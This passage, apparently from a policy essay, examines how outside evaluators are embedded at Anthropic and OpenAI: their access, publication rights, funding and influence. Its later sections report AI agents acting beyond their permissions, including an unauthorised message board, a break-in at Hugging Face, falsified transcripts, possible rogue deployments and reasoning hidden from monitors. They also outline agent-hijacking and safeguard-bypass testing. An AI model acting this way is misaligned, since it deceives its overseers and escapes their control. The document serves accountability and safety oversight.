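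These rules show what the NRC is worried about, but they don't prove that residents stay independent, and they don't cover the people above the residents. In the autumn of 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks in the fittings that pass through the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and prepared an order to shut it for inspection by the end of the year. After the owner objected, the agency let the reactor run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel in one place, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part because it wanted to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

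This deference occurred at headquarters, among people who did not work alongside the plant's staff. Beim likewise found much of the trouble in the layers of managers above the examiners. A company that takes in outside evaluators, or a government that sends them, therefore needs to consider how the evaluators' superiors might soften a finding, as well as how friendly the evaluators become with the company's staff.

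### How the two roles differ

| | Wartime adviser | Bank examiner | Nuclear resident inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | The commander | The regulator, for the public | The NRC, for the public |
| Basis of access | The commander's consent | Law | Law |
| Why staff talk | Findings mostly stay inside the command | The law requires answers, and good relations make work easier | The law requires access, and employees can raise their own concerns |
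| Who sees the findings | The commander, and others with permission | The bank and the regulator, usually in confidence | The plant, the NRC and, in large part, the public |
| Power to compel | None | The regulator can take enforcement action | The NRC can take enforcement action |

METR's position does not match any column. It resembles the nuclear residents in that it can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. But its access depends on Anthropic's consent and it can't order anything, so it is much closer to Blackett at Coastal Command. Amodei has since called for laws on embedded evaluators, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Until such a law passes, an evaluator who is refused a document can do little except say so in public.

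An employment contract also doesn't fully show where someone's loyalty lies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company. But METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a company could not lawfully audit it. The NRC would require a resident inspector to disclose such ties. The field is so small that excluding everyone with friends at an AI company might leave few people who could do the job. It is probably more realistic to require disclosure and choose team members who don't have close ties to the people they check.

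Candour is the hardest thing for an inspector to obtain, because the law can require a company to hand over documents but can't make an engineer mention a vague worry over lunch. Harold Larnder's rules at Coastal Command protected that sort of conversation by keeping embarrassing findings inside the command. An engineer at an AI company who expects to read about the worry in a public report may keep quiet. But an inspector also hears from people who would never approach the boss's adviser. An employee who has warned a manager about a safety problem and been ignored has good reason to tell someone who reports outside the company.

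Banking and nuclear power also show that some inspections can be more public than others. Regulators keep their warnings to banks confidential partly because a published warning could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, which might bring down a bank that could have recovered. If an AI evaluator finds a weakness that attackers could use, it makes sense to withhold the details until the company has fixed it. But secrecy also protects a timid inspector. If the examiners had published even a summary of what they asked each bank to fix, outsiders might have noticed the deference that Beim had to discover through interviews.

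### Whether one person can do both

The strongest reason to combine the roles is the shortage of experts. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how a test can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Few people have that knowledge, and most of them gained it by building or testing such systems. METR has about 35 employees, according to SE Gyges. Separate teams of advisers and inspectors at every large developer would compete for the same small pool of researchers.

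Combining the two roles may also produce better information. People invite someone useful to their meetings, and an evaluator who helps to fix a monitoring system will understand its faults better than one who only reads about it. The public also benefits more when the company corrects a fault before it causes an accident than when an evaluator reports it accurately afterwards.

The first argument for separation is that an evaluator who helps a company design that monitoring system in March would be criticising their own work if they judged it inadequate in June. Since 2002, US law has restricted this conflict in accounting by barring auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. Advising also creates gratitude and friendship, which make it harder to write a damaging report. And the company's staff can't judge what to say if they don't know whether they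 are speaking to a colleague or to the public's representative.

The nuclear residents' practice suggests how to separate inspecting from advising. They tell a plant promptly about a problem, which helps it, but they leave the plant to devise the repair and then check whether it worked. An AI evaluator could follow the same rule by describing a fault to the company and to its own superiors at once, and leaving the remedy to others. The company would lose some good advice, because the evaluator would sometimes know how to fix something and decline to help, so it would need other advisers, perhaps at a different organisation.

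One organisation could assign different people to advise and to inspect, with a barrier between them. Clubic reports that METR already has such a barrier, which stops its researchers on other projects with Anthropic from seeing the embedded team's work. The barrier protects Anthropic's secrets, and would also keep people from judging their own advice. But both groups would still have the same director, who might worry that a harsh report from one would make the other unwelcome.

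## Setting the terms for outside researchers inside AI developers

An external evaluator is an independent organisation that assesses an AI developer's models or safety practices. Unlike a bank examiner, it has no legal authority when it works inside a company, so the company must agree to what it can see, whom it can question and what it can publish. Companies agreed to very little before autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each offered more.

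### Outside testing before autumn 2026

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it let the team that later became METR try several early versions of the model, but never the final one. The team could not fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), so it could not tell what dangerous abilities a little extra training might bring out. The team did a similar pilot with Anthropic's Claude. Confidentiality agreements covered all of this work, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. When people began to call METR an auditor, it replied that it had not audited either model, because it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation and the right to tell outsiders what it found.

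In 2024 Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, much deeper access, but for research rather than oversight. It took him on as a contractor so that he could use its models much as an employee would. He studied whether Claude 3 Opus would scheme, or covertly pursue aims its developers did not intend. He asked for as little pay as possible and received no equity.

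Greenblatt thought that outsiders with this kind of access could do safety research without letting the company control how it was presented. But his contract forbade him to disclose confidential information without written permission, and Anthropic's communications team reviewed his message describing the arrangement. Other researchers objected that anyone who hoped for such access again would hesitate to criticise Anthropic. Greenblatt agreed that this was a concern for any research that depends on a company's models.

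Evaluators still worked under tight restrictions in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its summary that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post.

Evaluators also complained that they were testing models too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Companies use models internally long before releasing them, and a model with the wrong aims could do harm during that time, for instance by tampering with its successor. The risk also depends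 on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place a model runs. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

Blackett's group worked on the gun sites for a similar reason, since some of the radar's faults arose only there.

### The September pledges and the fight over publication

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside each leading developer and allowing them to publish their key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access" to its internal systems. OpenAI also said that month that evaluators should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*.

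At the end of the month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains nothing about how evaluators should do their work.

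OpenAI described its commitment under the accord as "independent assessments of our safety controls", in a post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company could satisfy that wording by letting someone test its monitoring software, without letting anyone check whether its managers follow its safety policy.

Evaluators published a letter asking for, at minimum, control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

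Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both privately wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. One of the two sources said Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October.

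Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports. The anonymous sources may have had their own reasons to talk during a negotiation, but Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

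Developers have good reason to fear leaks, since their training methods are valuable and an evaluator may work with a competitor next. But a trade secret can also be evidence of a safety risk. If a company found a cheaper training method that made its model more likely to hide its reasoning, an evaluator could hardly explain the risk without revealing something about the method.

On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let assessments be published promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. That month it also described how to carry out a broad assessment of alignment (whether models do what their developers intend), aimed at understanding the worst that a developer's AI agents might plausibly do. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's standard for experiments on unreleased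 models, which is that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

METR's wording is more precise than Altman's phrase because it makes clear which employee to compare an evaluator with. A company's accountants and its safety researchers are all employees, but they see very different information.

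### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. According to Reuters, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News reports that Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. Such sharing may be as valuable as the access to systems. E. C. Williams's team learned how the filter room worked partly by watching and assessing the people in it, and few of those details were in any record.

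Published accounts disagree about what METR cannot see. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the internal design of the models) are off limits. UA.News, retelling a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic can have those three things removed from METR's publications. The difference matters most for architecture, because a design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would weaken any monitor that reads the written reasoning. An evaluator who knew about the design could allow for that even if the details had to stay secret, but one who had never seen it might wrongly judge the monitor to be sound.

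Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can redact defined kinds of information before publication. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. METR can therefore publish the kind of embarrassing finding that Harold Larnder's rules kept inside Coastal Command.

METR is the only evaluator with these rights so far, because Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

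- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public.
- The top tier has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic has said it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and talking to others, including Hugging Face.

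Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. The wartime analysts also began with small jobs, and commanders trusted them with larger ones later. But it is awkward for the company under inspection to decide when its inspectors have earned more trust. If SecureBio found a serious flaw in the August report, it would need Anthropic's permission to publish the finding, knowing that Anthropic would soon decide how much more access to give it. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing its requirements for moving up a tier and basing the decision on competence and security.

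### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced separate agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said assessors would receive some of the internal resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needed. The four agreements differ considerably.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, or those of their successors. It will test four claims:

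- training did not reward subversion
- strong tests do not provoke it
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them
- a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it

Six people for four months is 24 person-months. In March, a single METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. Apollo's team will have time to follow up surprising results, but only within the scope that OpenAI and Apollo have already agreed on.

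METR has a narrower subject and more freedom within it. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), records of the model's attempts, and whatever OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this work was "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed in October. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

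Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms an evaluator has accepted. The nonprofit research lab will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring instead of doing the task. Its staff will see a few models, many transcripts and some unpublished tests. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

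OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is serious because one of Apollo's reasons for embedding evaluators was that severe risks can arise in internal use, long before release. The public will learn about such a risk from Transluce only if it also affects a released model. Transluce will still give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

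Goodfire's work is closer to an adviser's. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and will use its own software to analyse OpenAI's models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in making improvements, but it also plans to publish what it learns.

### Talking to OpenAI's staff

OpenAI's assessors can't freely question its engineers. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI approves in advance which employees the team may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must bring in OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages either. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026),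 she explains that conversations matter because they "help you find your blind spots."

Under terms quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an approved employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. When OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor stopped working for a week in August. Apollo could publish this if it had the monitor's logs and they showed the gap. Without the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, readers would learn only that Apollo had heard something it could not report.

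The rule has a reasonable purpose, because people misremember things. Freeman Dyson's stories about Basil Dickins show how hard it is to judge an accusation that rests on one person's memory. But OpenAI controls both the attestation and most of the logs that could make it unnecessary. A request for attestation would also tell OpenAI that somebody on a short list of approved staff had talked about the monitor. The engineer might decide not to mention the monitor, especially after October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers it accused of mishandling sensitive information.

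The requirement to involve OpenAI when an unapproved employee approaches an outside researcher probably does more harm. At a nuclear plant, an employee who thinks managers have ignored a danger can report it to a resident inspector. But if an OpenAI employee in the same position approaches a researcher, the company will hear about the conversation before it properly begins.

### Has OpenAI kept Altman's pledge?

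Two of the dismissed researchers were among the first to say that it has not. Tomek Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had real employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and that Altman had overpromised in September and OpenAI now wanted to walk the promise back. Mikita Balesni described watching outside auditors bargain with OpenAI for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why the auditors had to bargain when Altman had already promised access. Both researchers had reason to resent the company, but Korbak also had direct experience of what outside evaluators need, because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of those who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

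thezvi raises a more basic objection, that none of the four projects involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators partly to verify exactly that. All four organisations could do excellent work and still leave the public unable to tell whether OpenAI does what it has said it will do.

Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI dictate different terms to each assessor. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so the magazine is not a neutral critic. Different terms are also reasonable when the projects differ, since a team that studies one training run doesn't need the same records as a team that reviews tests. The complaint is stronger when it concerns rights that every assessor needs, such as the right to speak to staff in private.

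OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list and have a way to obtain statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

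That reply explains why OpenAI might start small, but it doesn't show that the company has kept the pledge. Transluce, which has an incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI, says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Anthropic also gave METR much broader access a month earlier, despite the lack of standards. The agreements may well satisfy the White House accord, which requires less than the pledge.

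OpenAI could still keep the pledge later. Nathan Calvin, another critic, called the projects reasonable if they are a first step. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, though they have not finalised the details. It would include access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. If the new terms still exclude unapproved staff and internal messages, it will be harder to explain those limits as part of a pilot.

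### Who pays the evaluators

METR, the largest evaluator in these arrangements, doesn't take money from the companies it examines. Most of its income comes from donations by individuals, foundations and Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of leading AI companies. In August 2026, METR reported funding commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months.

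METR accepts a significant number of free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for the use of their models. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Donors could in principle cover the considerable expense of replacing them, but they can't buy access to an unreleased model or a seat among a company's engineers. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that their privileged access comes at a cost. A well-funded evaluator probably worries more about losing access than about losing income.

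Transluce is also taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. According to thezvi's summary of a report by The Information, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but readers of its findings would want to know whether a sale is still possible, since its owners would then have a large financial interest in the buyer's opinion of the company.

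Independent funding also doesn't stop a company from keeping out an evaluator it doesn't want. Anthropic and OpenAI choose which organisations come in. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Those are proper reasons to reject someone, but a company could also decline to invite an evaluator known for harsh reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, assigns inspectors to a plant without asking the owner which ones it prefers.

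### How the terms compare with wartime practice

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies hardware and offices | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | METR's donors | No payment from OpenAI, which covers computing and devices |
| Who sets the questions | METR | Four claims agreed in advance | METR, within one training run | Scope agreed in advance |
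| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Checkpoints and records from one run | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts |
| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff only | Not among the access OpenAI lists | Approved researchers |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Redactions; OpenAI must attest to staff remarks that Apollo can't confirm | After redactions | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
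| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | No length reported | Six weeks |
| Route to the decision-maker | None reported | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's dispute procedure | Executives and the board's safety committee |

METR's position at Anthropic meets more of the wartime conditions than any of the others. Its team has nearly the same access to records that Blackett wanted analysts at headquarters to have. It can also look for problems nobody has pointed out, a freedom he valued.

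At OpenAI, METR has this freedom within one training run. Apollo and Transluce are more like a wartime section whose commander has set the question. Philip Morse and George Kimball advised analysts in that position to insist on seeing all the data that bore on the question. OpenAI has not promised that much access. Transluce's right to publish a list of refused requests, which no wartime analyst had, partly makes up for this. OpenAI may hesitate to refuse a reasonable request if it expects the refusal to appear in the final report.

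Transluce's six-week pilot is short by wartime standards. Morse and Kimball recommended six months for a field posting. Six weeks may be enough to review a set of tests, which a specialist can largely judge from documents and results, but it would hardly be enough to learn which written procedures a company's staff follow when they are in a hurry.

None of the published terms gives evaluators the right that the heads of the RAF's sections had to see the commander whenever necessary. Transluce comes closest. It can take disagreements about access, redactions and other conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, or raise them with the committee directly. The committee also gets a copy of the full report, which gives it information that the executives do not control, as the Butt report gave Churchill information that Bomber Command did not control. But Transluce's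 published terms do not oblige the executives or the committee to act on a finding, or even to respond to it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which came out before any of these agreements, warned that embedding might "not amount to much" if findings had little influence on decisions about development.

It is also uncertain how much the companies wanted their evaluators. Hugh Dowding and Frederick Pile asked for scientists because they had problems they couldn't solve. Anthropic volunteered, and no law required OpenAI to follow, but both acted amid public alarm over the Hugging Face attack and after signing the accord. A company that takes in evaluators mainly to reassure people may give them only good offices and polite answers. Montgomery's staff might have treated Basil Schonland's section that way if Schonland had been less senior. How freely Anthropic's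 engineers talk to METR's six people there, when the rules allow it, will be better evidence of what the company wants than the agreement is.

In the US Navy, Morse's central group could compare what analysts learned at different commands because the commands were all on the same side. This was one of the Navy's most useful practices, but competition between AI developers rules it out. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but a METR researcher who notices a fault at one company can't freely ask a colleague at the other whether it exists there too. A fault that both companies share may go unrecognised until one of the teams publishes it, so engineers at rival companies, as well as the public, have a reason to care how much a developer can redact.

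## Getting AI developers to act on outside findings

Outside researchers had been sending findings to AI developers for more than a year before the autumn 2026 contracts, and some of the developers' responses are public. Most of the public record comes from the evaluators and the developers, who both have reasons to present the work as useful.

### Testing gpt-oss before its release

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further. OpenAI can't recall such a model or add safeguards later, so its researchers first tried to find out how much harm a determined attacker could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned the model to make it as dangerous as they could, then checked whether it reached the "High" capability level for biology or cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy.

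OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise these methods. The reviewers received an early draft of the study, unpublished details of the training data and an hour to question its authors. According to METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR's 17 recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and to its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that judged whether the model had reached High.

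Some of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not this one, so a model's classification might depend on it. METR asked OpenAI to check the test's reliability and to train the attacker's version of the model on similar problems. OpenAI replaced a version of the test that had overestimated performance, retested all the models, and added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to the training data.

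OpenAI counts nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted. METR counts eight, probably because it considers one only partly addressed. That recommendation, for clear criteria for calling a model High, had the most bearing on the release. OpenAI first replied that it used "a holistic process", and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not tell METR the thresholds. METR could therefore help OpenAI measure the model more accurately, but did not know what result would have counted as too dangerous.

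OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers all three reviewers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It also explains why OpenAI declined three that reviewers had marked as urgent:

- Reviewers wanted every test to give the model many attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had partly done this and expected little further gain.
- They wanted to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI thought that would leave a major gap.
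- They wanted a comparison of how open and closed models refuse requests. OpenAI expected to learn little from it.

These are reasonable answers, and publishing them allowed other experts to disagree. But the two organisations' counts are inconsistent. OpenAI reports 12 urgent recommendations, and METR says it made six of them. That leaves six from the other reviewers, who by these counts made only five of the 22 recommendations in total. The exact adoption rates therefore deserve less weight than the specific changes.

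METR's account also needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI asked METR to remove one passage, which compared how the published study and an earlier draft treated the thresholds. METR says its conclusions did not change.

### A question about Claude's reasoning

METR's clearest effect on Anthropic began with a request for more detail. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic drafted a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Part of the argument was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. How far that is true depends on how Anthropic trained the model. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its written reasoning and still act on them.

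METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including some about training that puts pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic first replied that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic later published an account of how it had dealt with the problem in three of its models. METR had also proposed that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure on written reasoning, and Anthropic suggested steps toward this for future models.

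This is unusually good evidence of influence because METR describes both the original answer and the correction. Anthropic reviewed METR's account before publication and changed nothing. An Anthropic team was examining the report at the same time and might eventually have caught the error, but METR says Anthropic checked again because METR had asked.

In an earlier version of its review, METR listed 17 minor and six significant problems. In the final version, it listed nine minor and three significant ones. Some of these 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared. One remaining problem was that Opus 4 might recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

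The interviews provided much less evidence. METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers with employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account broadly matched the company's, but one interview could easily miss a mistake that only a few specialists knew about.

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low, so the review gave no reason to withdraw the models, which customers were already using. METR published four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or sections of them, in 2026. The last two, published in October and November, covered a report from August, so they came too late to affect it unless METR had already sent its comments privately. METR staff also helped test the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents,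 and the tests revealed new weaknesses at both companies.

### Flaws found by government testers

OpenAI acted fastest on security flaws. In July 2025 a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two flaws and at first thought attackers could not use them. The team then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. This attack worked about half the time and let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

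Britain's AI Security Institute had begun testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse that May. Its testers met OpenAI's staff about once a week and looked for prompts that would get past the safeguards on any question. OpenAI gave them versions of its models without some of the usual guardrails, showed them its monitoring models' reasoning, and turned off the system that would have banned their accounts. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI corrected product settings, changed how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

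There is little reason to doubt that OpenAI made the fixes, although it wrote this account partly to advertise the partnerships. The testers could demonstrate each flaw, OpenAI had an obvious interest in fixing it, and the engineers who received the reports could make the repair. Coastal Command changed the spacing of its depth charges under similar conditions. The repairs also did not require OpenAI to stop selling the products.

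### Four companies and one public report

In February and March 2026, METR studied whether AI agents working inside the leading developers could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. No single fix could remove this risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning, along with unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI.

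METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very hard to stop. METR expected such deployments to become much harder to stop within months. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report also documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

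METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which unpublished information about them METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to veto it. This gave METR more freedom than its earlier agreements had.

The companies kept a good deal of control in other ways. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the project without anyone telling the public, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The company with the worst results would have had the strongest reason to leave, so the four that stayed may look better than the industry as a whole. Companies could also remove or anonymise unpublished information, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

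METR acknowledged that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the project's design and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary caution, but avoiding comparisons has a bigger downside, because customers and regulators would need them to know which company to press for improvements.

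The private reports may have had more effect than the public one. They could be blunter, like the reports that stayed inside an RAF command, and they went to organisations that could act on them. But outsiders can't check this, and METR's summary of the project describes no change by a company in response. Any changes OpenAI made after the report appeared in May did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

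### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study the break-in while its own investigation was still under way. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they had set up without permission, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

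The three agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, such as how the agents had reasoned and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. The agreement excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. METR had just published its own view of what a thorough investigation needs. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to run the models involved and search their training data, and thought the work could take weeks or months.

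OpenAI initially offered the investigators two days on its premises. They started with about 80 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent. They asked for more and got about 200, along with the full record of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions from this material, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days in early August.

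On the second visit, the investigators measured how much they were missing. They took 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. With so small a sample, the true traceable share could have been anywhere from about 4 to 48 per cent. OpenAI then repeated the check on about 300 messages and traced 25 per cent.

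In response, OpenAI invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time they could match 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent that had probably written them. They also discovered that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts, which the investigators would have missed if they had stopped after the first two days. Their check on the data is the best evidence that they influenced OpenAI during the inquiry, because it measured how much was missing and OpenAI then supplied most of it.

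They still could not run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either.

The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they described as forthcoming. They had far too little time to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so they left most of the analysis to agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 worth of free credits, and the agents produced more than a thousand pages. The investigators ran 12 searches of all the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, but didn't have time to read much of the output from three.

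Greenblatt wrote in August, in a post quoted by Mother Jones, that outputs from the AI analysis agents "were often missing key details, wrong, overconfident". About 5 per cent of the attacking agents had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. As an analyst, the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

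OpenAI could remove any unpublished information from the report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text. They wrote that it had not, apart from cases they noted.

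OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. They worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from letting outsiders investigate serious incidents, and they admitted that this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stood by their conclusions. In a discussion titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one reader praised their work but argued that a report over which OpenAI had so much control could not be called independent.

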